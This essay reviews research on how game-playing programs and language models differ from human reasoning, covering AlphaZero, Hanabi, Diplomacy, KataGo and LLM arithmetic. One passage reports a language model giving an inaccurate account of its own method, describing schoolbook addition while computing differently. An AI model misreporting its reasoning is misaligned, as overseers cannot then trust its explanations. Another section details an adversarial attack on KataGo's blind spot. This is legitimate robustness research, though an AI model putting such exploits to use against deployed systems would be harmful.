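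Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern across the layers of another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy and its deeper layers with only 50–65%. They call the deeper representations alien, which may be too strong, because a layer that selects a move doesn't need to retain as much description of the board. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether AlphaZero's later layers were also retaining less of this description or were using concepts missing from the researchers' list.

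Chance in training can determine which opening moves a program prefers. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and looked at the network's preferences without search. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 10%, with nearly all the remaining probability on the other reply. Anyone who had watched a network could easily predict its preference, but someone who knew only the training method and the best theory of the opening could not have done better than guess.

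AlphaZero also developed its opening repertoire differently from people. At first, people overwhelmingly preferred to open by moving the king's pawn two squares, and they added other first moves over the centuries. AlphaZero started by treating all 20 possible first moves alike, then narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues point out that the historical record leaves out human beginners, who may also have tried every first move.

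### Learning from the strange moves

Go players started to borrow from the machines almost at once. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo defeated in October 2015, said that the match had made him a better player. By October 2017, other players were experimenting with AlphaGo's moves. According to Nextgov, they were not yet winning consistently with them, perhaps because they didn't know how to follow up the moves. A player can copy a move from a game record, but the record shows only one continuation, and a human opponent will probably choose another.

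A later chess experiment gave players the continuations as well. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a study they first released in 2023, tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. They started from AlphaZero's search, which keeps a record of the line it chose and of worse lines it considered. A concept, in their sense, is a set of weights on the network's internal activity that separates the two:

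concept = the simplest *v* for which *v* · *z*(chosen line) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse line) at every step

Here *z* is the network's activity at a given step, and *v* · *z* is a weighted sum of that activity. The simplest *v* has the smallest total weight, and in practice it leaves out most of the activity.

Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if an early, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts could be described no better using AlphaZero's games than using human games.

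They then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of positions, studied the same positions with AlphaZero's calculations, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
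| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one position, a grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on a good central square immediately. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move beside the black king, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seems pointless until four moves later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better after this sacrifice because the black pawn has moved, and would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square. The grandmaster was following two sound heuristics, to bring pieces out quickly and not to give up a queen for less valuable pieces, but the winning idea was an exception to both.

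The results suggest that people can learn to foresee some moves that at first seem unnatural. But they are weak evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts, because all four were taught and there was no untaught group to compare them with. Schut and colleagues did make a comparison when they taught the early version of AlphaZero. They also trained it on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less from those. The grandmasters may simply have realised after the first round that the answers would be odd and started looking for odd moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who search for hidden ideas every day.

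Even that less flattering explanation would help an observer somewhat, because he would have learned when to distrust his first guess. But these players were among the best in the world, and the researchers had picked the positions because a weaker program could learn from them. After the lesson, the players still missed AlphaZero's choice more than half the time.

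## Games with partners and hidden information

In chess and Go, a program loses nothing if people find its moves baffling. In a game with partners it may lose a great deal, because they have to work out what its moves mean. There are often many equally good ways to assign meanings to moves, and partners need to use the same one. Such a shared arrangement, which works because everyone follows it, is called a convention. Driving has one too: drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and a visitor can't work out which side a country uses by thinking harder about traffic.

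Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a small game. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers without talking. They score nothing if they pick different levers, while a match earns 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. A program that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine 1-point levers. Two programs trained separately in this way match only about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do much better if both picked the 0.9 lever, which they could coordinate on because it is the only one that stands out.

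### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see their partners' cards but not their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a pile of each colour in ascending order. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited supply of hints. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all of a partner's cards that match it. Three wrong plays end the game, and a perfect score is 25.

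Hints are scarce in the card game Hanabi, so players benefit from giving them extra meaning. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes programs that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that its newest card was safe to play. A person would think the hint was about red or yellow cards. Other programs can't read such codes either. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning programs from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together.

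Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, tries to stop these codes from forming. Before each training game, it shuffles any labels that make no difference to the rules, such as the colours in Hanabi, and it does so separately for each player. A card that one copy sees as red may look blue to the other, so a code that relies on "red" stops working. The program learns the policy that maximises:

average over all relabellings φ of score(own policy, φ(partner's policy))

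Here φ(partner's policy) is the partner's policy with its labels swapped. In the lever game, this leads players to choose the 0.9 lever, because swapping the labels makes the other nine impossible to tell apart.

Shuffling prevents only the codes that depend on labels. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) notes that some other-play programs use colour hints to tell a partner to discard its fifth card, a code that can work whatever the colours are called. The paper also collects published two-player scores, some of which appear below. SAD is a program trained by self-play, and SAD+AUX is a variant of it.

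| Program | With itself | With unfamiliar programs | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | Not reported |
| SAD+AUX | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The scores come from experiments with different conditions, so small differences mean little. But nobody could have predicted from the first column how differently the programs would do with unfamiliar partners. A program can also work well with other machines and still do badly with people, as SAD+AUX did.

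*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduces a stricter method. A private code can form only if a program discovers, by trial and error, that a certain hint tends to go with some hidden fact. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, explain how the method breaks this link:

1. The partner gives a hint, such as "red".
2. The training procedure replaces the hidden cards with imaginary ones that fit everything the hints literally say. It draws them as if the partner had chosen all its past actions at random.
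3. The procedure rewards the program for what its next action would achieve with the imaginary cards.

The imaginary newest card is no more likely to be playable than the literal hints imply, so a program gains nothing by treating "red" as a signal to play it. Training this way produces a level 1 program, which takes hints at face value. A level 2 program trains the same way but assumes that its partner's past actions came from a level 1 program, and each later level likewise assumes a partner one level below. Each level can read more into a hint than the one before.

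In three-player Hanabi, other-play programs averaged 24.0 points with copies of themselves and 17.4 with separately trained programs. Level 1 programs gave up some of the score that conventions make possible, but they did almost as well with separately trained programs (20.4) as with copies of themselves (20.5). With a program that imitates people, however, Level 1 programs scored only 13.1 and other-play programs 12.2, so a program can avoid private conventions without learning the ones that people use.

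Fukushima and Puphal measured how much people and programs rely on conventions. For every card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, then compared this with how often plays actually failed. If the literal information implied a 30% failure rate and only 4% of plays failed, the gap would be 26 percentage points. The gap was 1.6 points for level 1 programs, 21.7 for level 5 programs and 26.2 for people. The human games came from a website where players teach one another a system of conventions.

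The level 5 program scored higher than people, averaging 24.2 against 18.5, but it did not play much more like them than a weaker program did. In the situations where people and programs both used conventions, people were much closer to level 2 than to level 1, but not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. The largest difference involved hints that point to one card to convey information about another. After colour hints of this kind, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for level 5.

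### How people judged their partners

Siu and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games of Hanabi with a program trained by other-play and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Participants didn't know which partner was which. Their scores with the two were similar, with no statistically significant difference, but they strongly preferred SmartBot. They found it easier to understand, trusted it more, and thought it understood them better. Of eight questions comparing the partners, only the one about mental effort showed no clear preference. Some people found the other-play program undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the other-play program unpredictable.

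Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the other-play program, and their totals over three games were 20 to 35 points higher with it than with SmartBot. All three still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the questionnaire allowed. The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play program lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

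This is probably because experienced players expect hints to follow the conventions they know. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a later study in which 241 people played with several programs, reports that SmartBot uses common human conventions. In that study too, the team's score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures, such as how varied a program's actions were and how well it worked with other programs.

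These results don't show that learned programs are unpredictable in principle. Participants played only three games with each partner, and they might have learned the other-play program's habits with more practice. Siu and colleagues found that scores improved in the second set of games, whichever partner people had.

### Learning a partner's habits in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues studied a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many onion soups as they can. They had expected training by self-play to cause more trouble in cooperation than in competition. In their example, a program in a competitive game plans for the best possible opponent and expects to score 3. If the opponent makes a mistake, the program may score 7. In a cooperative game, the program might choose a plan worth 8 if its partner does the right thing, but if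 the partner makes a mistake, both may score 1.

The researchers trained some programs with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, and others with a model of human play. They first tested the programs with a second human model, which stood in for a real person. The self-play programs did far worse with this partner than with copies of themselves, and struggled to match a program that only imitated people. Part of the loss was unavoidable, because the simulated person was slower and less skilled than a copy. But a program trained with the simulated person did much better, so the self-play programs had also failed to adapt.

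Sixty people then each played with one type of program. The programs trained with a human model earned significantly more than the self-play programs overall, with a clear advantage in three of the five kitchens. The difference was smaller than in the simulation, possibly because real people adapted to their partners. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games in which people seemed to be obstructing the program on purpose. With those games included, the advantage over simple self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

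Some of the self-play programs' mistakes came from rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their play usually depended on everyone walking in one direction for each part of the task, and they kept bumping into people going the other way until the people gave up. In another kitchen, they always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. The programs surprised people at first, but their habits made them fairly easy to predict with practice.

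Programs can also learn to cope with several conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a program trained with partners that followed deliberately varied conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it helped 25 users score higher on average than they would have with an expert human partner. But training with partners who pursue the same goal in different ways may not prepare a program for a partner with a different goal. In one case from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a program trained with varied partners to maximise the score spoiled a person's tomato soup by adding onions.

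### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support attacks by its own side or by other players, so it is almost impossible to win without cooperating. In the version without negotiation, players can communicate only through their moves.

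Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tested several ways of training a program for this version. One program, DORA, learned from scratch by self-play. Two others, both called Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for departing from human play. During planning, each player in their training games maximised:

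expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the player's policy and τ is a policy learned by imitating people's games. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are:

D(π, τ) = Σ π(*a*) × log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*))

The sum runs over all the available actions *a*. D is zero when the two policies are the same, and becomes large when the player often chooses actions that people almost never choose. λ sets the strength of the penalty. After enough planning, the probability of each action approaches:

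π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(expected score of *a* / λ)

As an invented example, suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, although B's expected score is 0.1 higher. The table shows how often the program would choose B.

| λ | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 10% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% |

When λ is very large, the program copies people's choices, including their mistakes, and when λ is zero, it ignores those choices. Even a very small λ can matter, because if A and B had the same expected score, the program would choose each exactly as often as people do. A weak penalty can therefore keep a program to human conventions when several conventions are equally good, while letting it correct people's mistakes.

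When the Diplodocus programs planned a move, they assumed that players differed in how closely they followed human habits, with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, they chose their own moves with a λ of 0.0001, the value least tied to human habits. This let them plan for humanlike partners and opponents without making all the same mistakes.

62 people played against these programs, DORA and BRBot, in a tournament of 200 games. Each game had one program and six people. BRBot had learned to do as well as possible against players that simply imitate people. The ranks below include only the 43 people and programs that played at least five games. If all seven players in a game were equally good, each would score about 14% on average.

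| Program | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The differences between the top three programs are too small to show which was best, but DORA was clearly worse. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which also criticised DORA. One thought it misjudged what people were likely to do and did not allow for players who would rather take revenge than make the best move.

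All three experts chose one of the Diplodocus programs as the strongest and one as the most humanlike, but they disagreed about which. One expert called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another, who saw different games, called it very weak. The first would have liked it as a partner, partly because he thought it was "quite predictable in what motivates it to change alliances". The third said it sometimes made moves that were stronger than a person's but that no one would expect from a person.

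Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program that began by imitating people and then continued with ordinary self-play. Like DORA, it got worse at predicting human moves as training went on. Diplodocus-High, which was penalized for departing from human play, became much stronger while still predicting human moves well. Earlier work with the same kind of penalty had found that a program that did some planning could predict people's moves as well as pure imitation did, or better. In chess, by contrast, adding search without such a penalty made Maia worse at predicting human moves.

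### Unpredictable on purpose in poker

Poker players face only opponents, and they need to hide what they know from them. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player who has either a certain winner or nothing bets another $100. Her opponent can pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so he breaks even by calling if one bet in three is a bluff. He does better by folding if she bluffs less often than that, and by calling if she bluffs more often, so her best strategy is to bluff at random on one in three of her bets. Even an opponent who knew this strategy exactly couldn't tell whether a particular bet was a bluff.

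Pluribus, a program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, learned six-player poker by self-play and beat top professionals in 2019. It made "donk bets" far more often than professionals, though most advice treated them as a mistake. In a donk bet, a player who only matched a bet in the previous round opens the next round by betting. But its play matched the usual advice against "limping", or entering a hand by matching the minimum bet instead of raising, except from one position at the table.

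Some of the professionals said that Pluribus used bet sizes that people don't, and that it was hard to work out its cards. The unusual bet sizes suggest that it had found options people neglected. The difficulty of working out its cards is weaker evidence about whether it thinks like a person, since any good poker player should be hard to read. Bakhtin and colleagues mention six-player poker as a game where self-play succeeded without the cooperation problems of Diplomacy, because poker players are mostly trying to beat one another.

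### Stronger chess engines as worse teammates

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used a cooperative form of chess in which two teammates share a side. A coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or weak teammate plays it, and the two can't consult each other. The weak teammate was a Maia engine that imitates fairly weak online players. Hamade and colleagues designed three engines as strong partners for it, and matched each team against one that paired Maia with Leela, the self-taught engine.

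| Engine | How it chooses a move | Score in tag-team chess | Score alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | Considers who might make the next two moves | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Tree | Searches ahead using Maia's own judgments | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Attuned | Uses a version of Leela retrained on mixed-team games | 55.0% | 12.5% |

Draws count as half a win, so any score above 50% beats Leela's team. All three engines made better partners than Leela despite being much weaker on their own. Weakness alone did not help, since a team of two Maias scored only 7.5%.

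Being a good partner was only part of the reason, because the engines could also lead the other team's Maia into mistakes. In tests by Hamade and colleagues, a version of Expector that only set traps for its opponents scored 62.5%, while a version that only tried to help its partner scored 57%. Both abilities depend on predicting a weaker player, but the more effective one, setting traps, works against that player instead of cooperating.

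The engines had to suit their partner's style as well as its strength. Expector lost when its partner was a weakened version of Stockfish that played about as well as Maia but chose very different moves. It did better with models of 23 individual players, winning by a significant margin with 18 of them, even though it relied on a general model of players at their level. No people took part in these matches, so it is unclear how well the engines would work with human partners.

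Strength can also make an engine a worse judge of its teammates' moves. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated a team of Maia and an about equally strong version of Leela. When the two disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. Maia alone scored 40% against the team's opponent. With a strong version of Stockfish as the judge, the team scored at most 50%, although Stockfish would have scored 94% playing alone. With a judge that had learned only from the team's results, the team scored 54%.

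This is probably because Stockfish judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when in fact weaker players would. But learning about teammates was no longer an advantage when Leela was much stronger than Maia. Among these teams, Stockfish was the better judge in the least unequal one, and neither judge improved on Leela alone in the most unequal ones.

### When greater strength narrows the choice

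In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every best strategy guarantees the same minimum result against any opponent, so a program can safely use any of them without knowing which its opponent has chosen. Stronger programs should increasingly agree on a move when it is the only best one, but they may still differ when two moves are equally good, as in the opening that AlphaZero's separate training runs played differently.

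In a game with partners, choosing differently from a partner can ruin the result for both players. The same method, DORA, produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy but poor play with people in the full game. Bakhtin and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that, of two equally well-trained Diplomacy programs, the first can look very weak when most of the other players are copies of the second, and vice versa. More training can make each program better at its own conventions without making those conventions more alike.

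Some conventions may be less arbitrary than they look. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate program for each kitchen, and suggest that one program trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general habits, perhaps the same ones people use. But when several conventions are equally good, an observer can't predict the choice just by working out the best play. Even with unlimited computing power, he couldn't tell which of nine identical levers a program had learned to pull unless he knew how its training had gone or had watched it play.

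## Shortcuts that machines develop for themselves

A program's shortcuts, like its conventions, can depend on how its training went. If a Go program learns to judge positions by different rules from the ones people use, those rules should sometimes lead to mistakes that people don't make.

### A blind spot in Go

KataGo, which learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. During training, this attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

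The attacker exploits positions in which KataGo's stones form a large ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring and often puts its chance of winning above 99% until just before it loses the stones. The table shows how often the attacker won as KataGo searched more before each move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
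| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations. Running 10 million, more than 2,000 times as many, takes it more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The extra computation makes the mistake less common, as one would expect if it comes from a shortcut, but KataGo still lost most games with 10 million simulations.

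The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. A spectator who knew only how well each program normally plays would have been confident that KataGo would win, just as the novice is confident that Deep Blue will beat her. That confidence can be wrong when someone has trained the opponent to find a program's weak spot.

KataGo's developer suggested that its weakness came from its type of neural network, which analyses small areas of the board and combines the results. Such a network might learn a local test for whether stones are safe, and the test might fail on large groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this explanation by training a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and it had the same weakness. They now suspect self-play, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore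 positions that all the copies misjudge.

They also tested two repairs. KataGo's developer had been adding positions with rings to its training since December 2022. Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, an attacker looked for weaknesses and the copy then trained against it. Both repairs worked against the attackers used in training, but new or retrained attackers still won often. Every defender in the table used 65,536 simulations per move.

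| Defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on positions with rings | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% |

Most of the reliable new attacks used rings again, with small changes to the ring's size or the stones inside it. A person who has learned the danger once can recognise it despite these changes. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea.

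### How language models add

Addition is a useful test because a short, exact method exists and language models have read many descriptions of it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four models and found that they did not use this method.

Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons, the small units that make up a network, while language models solved problems such as 226 − 68. One neuron in the model Llama3-8B was highly active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raised the score of the correct answer, in this case 158, and together they usually made the correct answer the highest-scoring one. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

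To test the idea, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model got problems wrong because the rules that applied gave too little support to the right answer, not because there were too few of them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a single sum, 36 + 59, through Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used two paths at once:

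1. A rough path added a number near 36 to a number near 60, and concluded that the answer was near 92.
2. An exact path looked only at the last digits. It had memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.
3. The model combined the two and answered 95.

Combining the two paths gives the answer without carrying. Suppose the rough path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, and the exact path finds that the last digit is 5, so the answer must be 95. If the rough path went wrong while the exact path worked, the answer would be off by a multiple of ten, such as 85 instead of 95.

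When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. But when they traced how it had produced the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever internal changes improved its predictions.

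Other research suggests that the models' methods are more systematic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a spiral, and propose that the models add by rotating it like the hand of a clock. For instance, a circle with ten positions keeps track of the last digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for hundreds, tens and units. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), one Llama model uses the same mechanism to add ordinary numbers, months and hours, and that mechanism consists of several parallel computations, each ambiguous on its own.

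These findings may be partly compatible. A rough estimate is a heuristic because it leaves out some of the digits, but a model can combine several partial calculations to get the exact answer. A method can also be unlike any that people use without being a heuristic. Predicting the model's answers depends on whether its method works on every sum or fails on some.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of 2025 on a hundred random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, asking for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of those by GPT-5 and 92% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one, the model put a number's digits in the wrong columns before adding. In the other, it carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when a column added up to 10.

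GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It reads long numbers in groups of three digits, and Bie and colleagues think that leftover digits make it more likely to line the numbers up wrongly. No person would find a 60-digit sum easier than a 59-digit one for this reason. But the errors are systematic, and anyone who knows how GPT-5 splits up numbers can predict the pattern.

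The carrying mistakes look more like variance. They are largely consistent with an independent chance *p* of a slip at each borderline column, so the chance of getting through *n* such columns is:

P(no slip) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1% and there are 20 borderline columns, the model avoids a slip 82% of the time. An observer can predict how often the model will fail and what the mistake will look like, but not which column it will be in. A rough estimate would also be least reliable in the borderline columns. This fits the method Lindsey and colleagues traced, although Bie and colleagues did not look inside the models.

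A model that can run code needs these methods less. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could use a short program to add the numbers, and its remaining errors came from not using the program or from miscopying the result.

### Traces of next-word training

Some shortcuts come from language models' training in predicting the next word. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts from this that models will be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. ("Autoregression" means predicting each word from the words before it.)

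One test used a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding steps are the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Favouring likely sentences is a reasonable way to resolve doubt, since most text is ordinary, but it causes errors when the message is unusual.

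In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy was 92% on the most likely messages and 47% on the least likely. Reasoning had made the model much better at both but had not closed the gap.

o1-preview also worked harder on unusual tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens on the second version. The length of its reasoning therefore revealed a difference that its accuracy did not.

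McCoy and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may favour lines of thought that end in a plausible answer. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes similar behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, which decoded a cipher correctly but kept questioning the result because it "does not make sense in English".

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested a related weakness in six newer models by having them count letters. They were correct 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. On one item, GPT-5.4 went from 0 correct answers out of 100 to 100. The two Claude models made no mistakes either way.

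Extra reasoning helped less with altered versions of famous puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 149 variations of 25 well-known logic puzzles. The models solved the originals almost perfectly, but on the variations they often repeated a memorised solution that no longer applied and did significantly worse than people. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that reasoning models of the time also tended to fail on famous puzzles altered to make them trivial.

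The difference may be that counting letters one by one can correct a wrong first impression, whereas a model that mistakes an altered puzzle for the original can reason at length about the wrong problem. These puzzle results are more than a year old, and newer models may do better. The results still suggest looking for errors in problems that closely resemble famous ones.

### Clear concepts, human or alien

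The shortcuts so far are rules for reaching an answer. A system might also divide up the world differently from people, in which case they could struggle even to describe its rules. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, has a conjecture about when this would happen. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, describes it in four stages:

1. Very simple models are easy to understand.
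2. Somewhat larger ones are confusing, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled versions.
3. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like human ones.
4. Beyond human ability, their concepts stay clear but become alien.

*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* gives little evidence. For the third stage, it cites Olah's observation that the image-recognition network InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, and it gives no example of the fourth. AlphaZero partly fits the later stages, since it learned many human chess concepts, some of which later became harder to detect as it improved. Hubinger adds that people might still understand alien concepts with help from AI systems.

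The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has developed, gives more reason for hope. It holds that the world makes some concepts useful to almost any mind. To predict where a thrown stone will land, for example, it helps to know its speed and direction but not the arrangement of its atoms. Very different minds should therefore arrive at many of the same concepts. AlphaZero's humanlike piece values fit this prediction.

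*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that larger models and more varied data and tasks drive this convergence. One way to test this is to list the items that each network represents as most similar to a given item, then measure how much the lists overlap. If two networks' lists of the ten items most similar to "dog" have four in common, the overlap is 40%.

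*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the evidence supports only a more limited convergence. Larger networks can get higher similarity scores for unrelated reasons. After a correction for this, networks still increasingly give items the same close neighbours, but most of the evidence that their overall arrangements converge disappears. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that two networks can give an item the same neighbours at different distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the evidence for wider convergence, so whether the overall arrangements converge remains open.

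Even strong convergence would not show that the shared concepts are human ones, because these tests compare networks only with one another. The Go programs, for example, probably share a blind spot that people lack. The attacker trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A player that loses to amateurs should otherwise never beat either of them.

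The blind spot is also a problem for at least the strongest form of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Amateurs easily learn to recognise a ring of stones, and the concept can decide a game, but several superhuman programs did not learn it well enough to avoid losing. Such rings may have mattered too rarely in self-play for the programs to learn the concept properly. If so, a capable system can lack a useful, easily learned concept because it rarely mattered in training.

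### What an observer can find out

Watching a system in normal use may reveal very little about its shortcuts. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the blind spot before their attacker did. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned to exploit it by studying the attacker's games, and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help.

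What people learned also remained useful after the repairs. Anyone who expected rings in general to remain a weakness would have been right about each later version, though someone who had only memorised one winning game would have had trouble.

Looking inside a model can show how it reached a particular answer, but the tools often fail. Lindsey and colleagues say their tools gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they find a mechanism, they can test it by changing it. In one case, a model completing a citation used its rule for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to predict the year 1995. When the researchers substituted the rule for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected.

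That test doesn't always work. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B. He could read from its internal activity whether a column needed a carry. But when he altered that activity to reverse the carry, the model gave the expected answer in at most 12.5% of cases. The model may store the information in a more complicated form, or may not use it as the schoolbook method does.

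Knowing how developers trained a system can help people predict its errors before they see any. *Embers of Autoregression* used the fact that models are trained to predict the next word to predict where they would do badly, and its experiments confirmed those predictions. But the paper deliberately tested tasks that were expected to be hard, so its results don't indicate how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

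Predictions are also less reliable when a model can choose among several methods. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) presents a formula for how accuracy falls as problems get longer. The formula fitted Gemini Flash and a DeepSeek model on addition but failed completely for Gemini Pro. The paper suggests that Pro may use different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the researchers told Pro to follow a specific procedure, the formula fitted it as well.

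## Whether language models lose human biases as they improve

Language models learn from human writing, so they could pick up human biases that a self-taught Go program would never encounter. Humanlike errors became more common as OpenAI's early models grew, then almost disappeared within one generation.

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the solver must say how long it took to fill half the cave. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59, because the colony doubles on the last day. The researchers wrote 150 new puzzles because the models had probably read the most famous ones along with their solutions.

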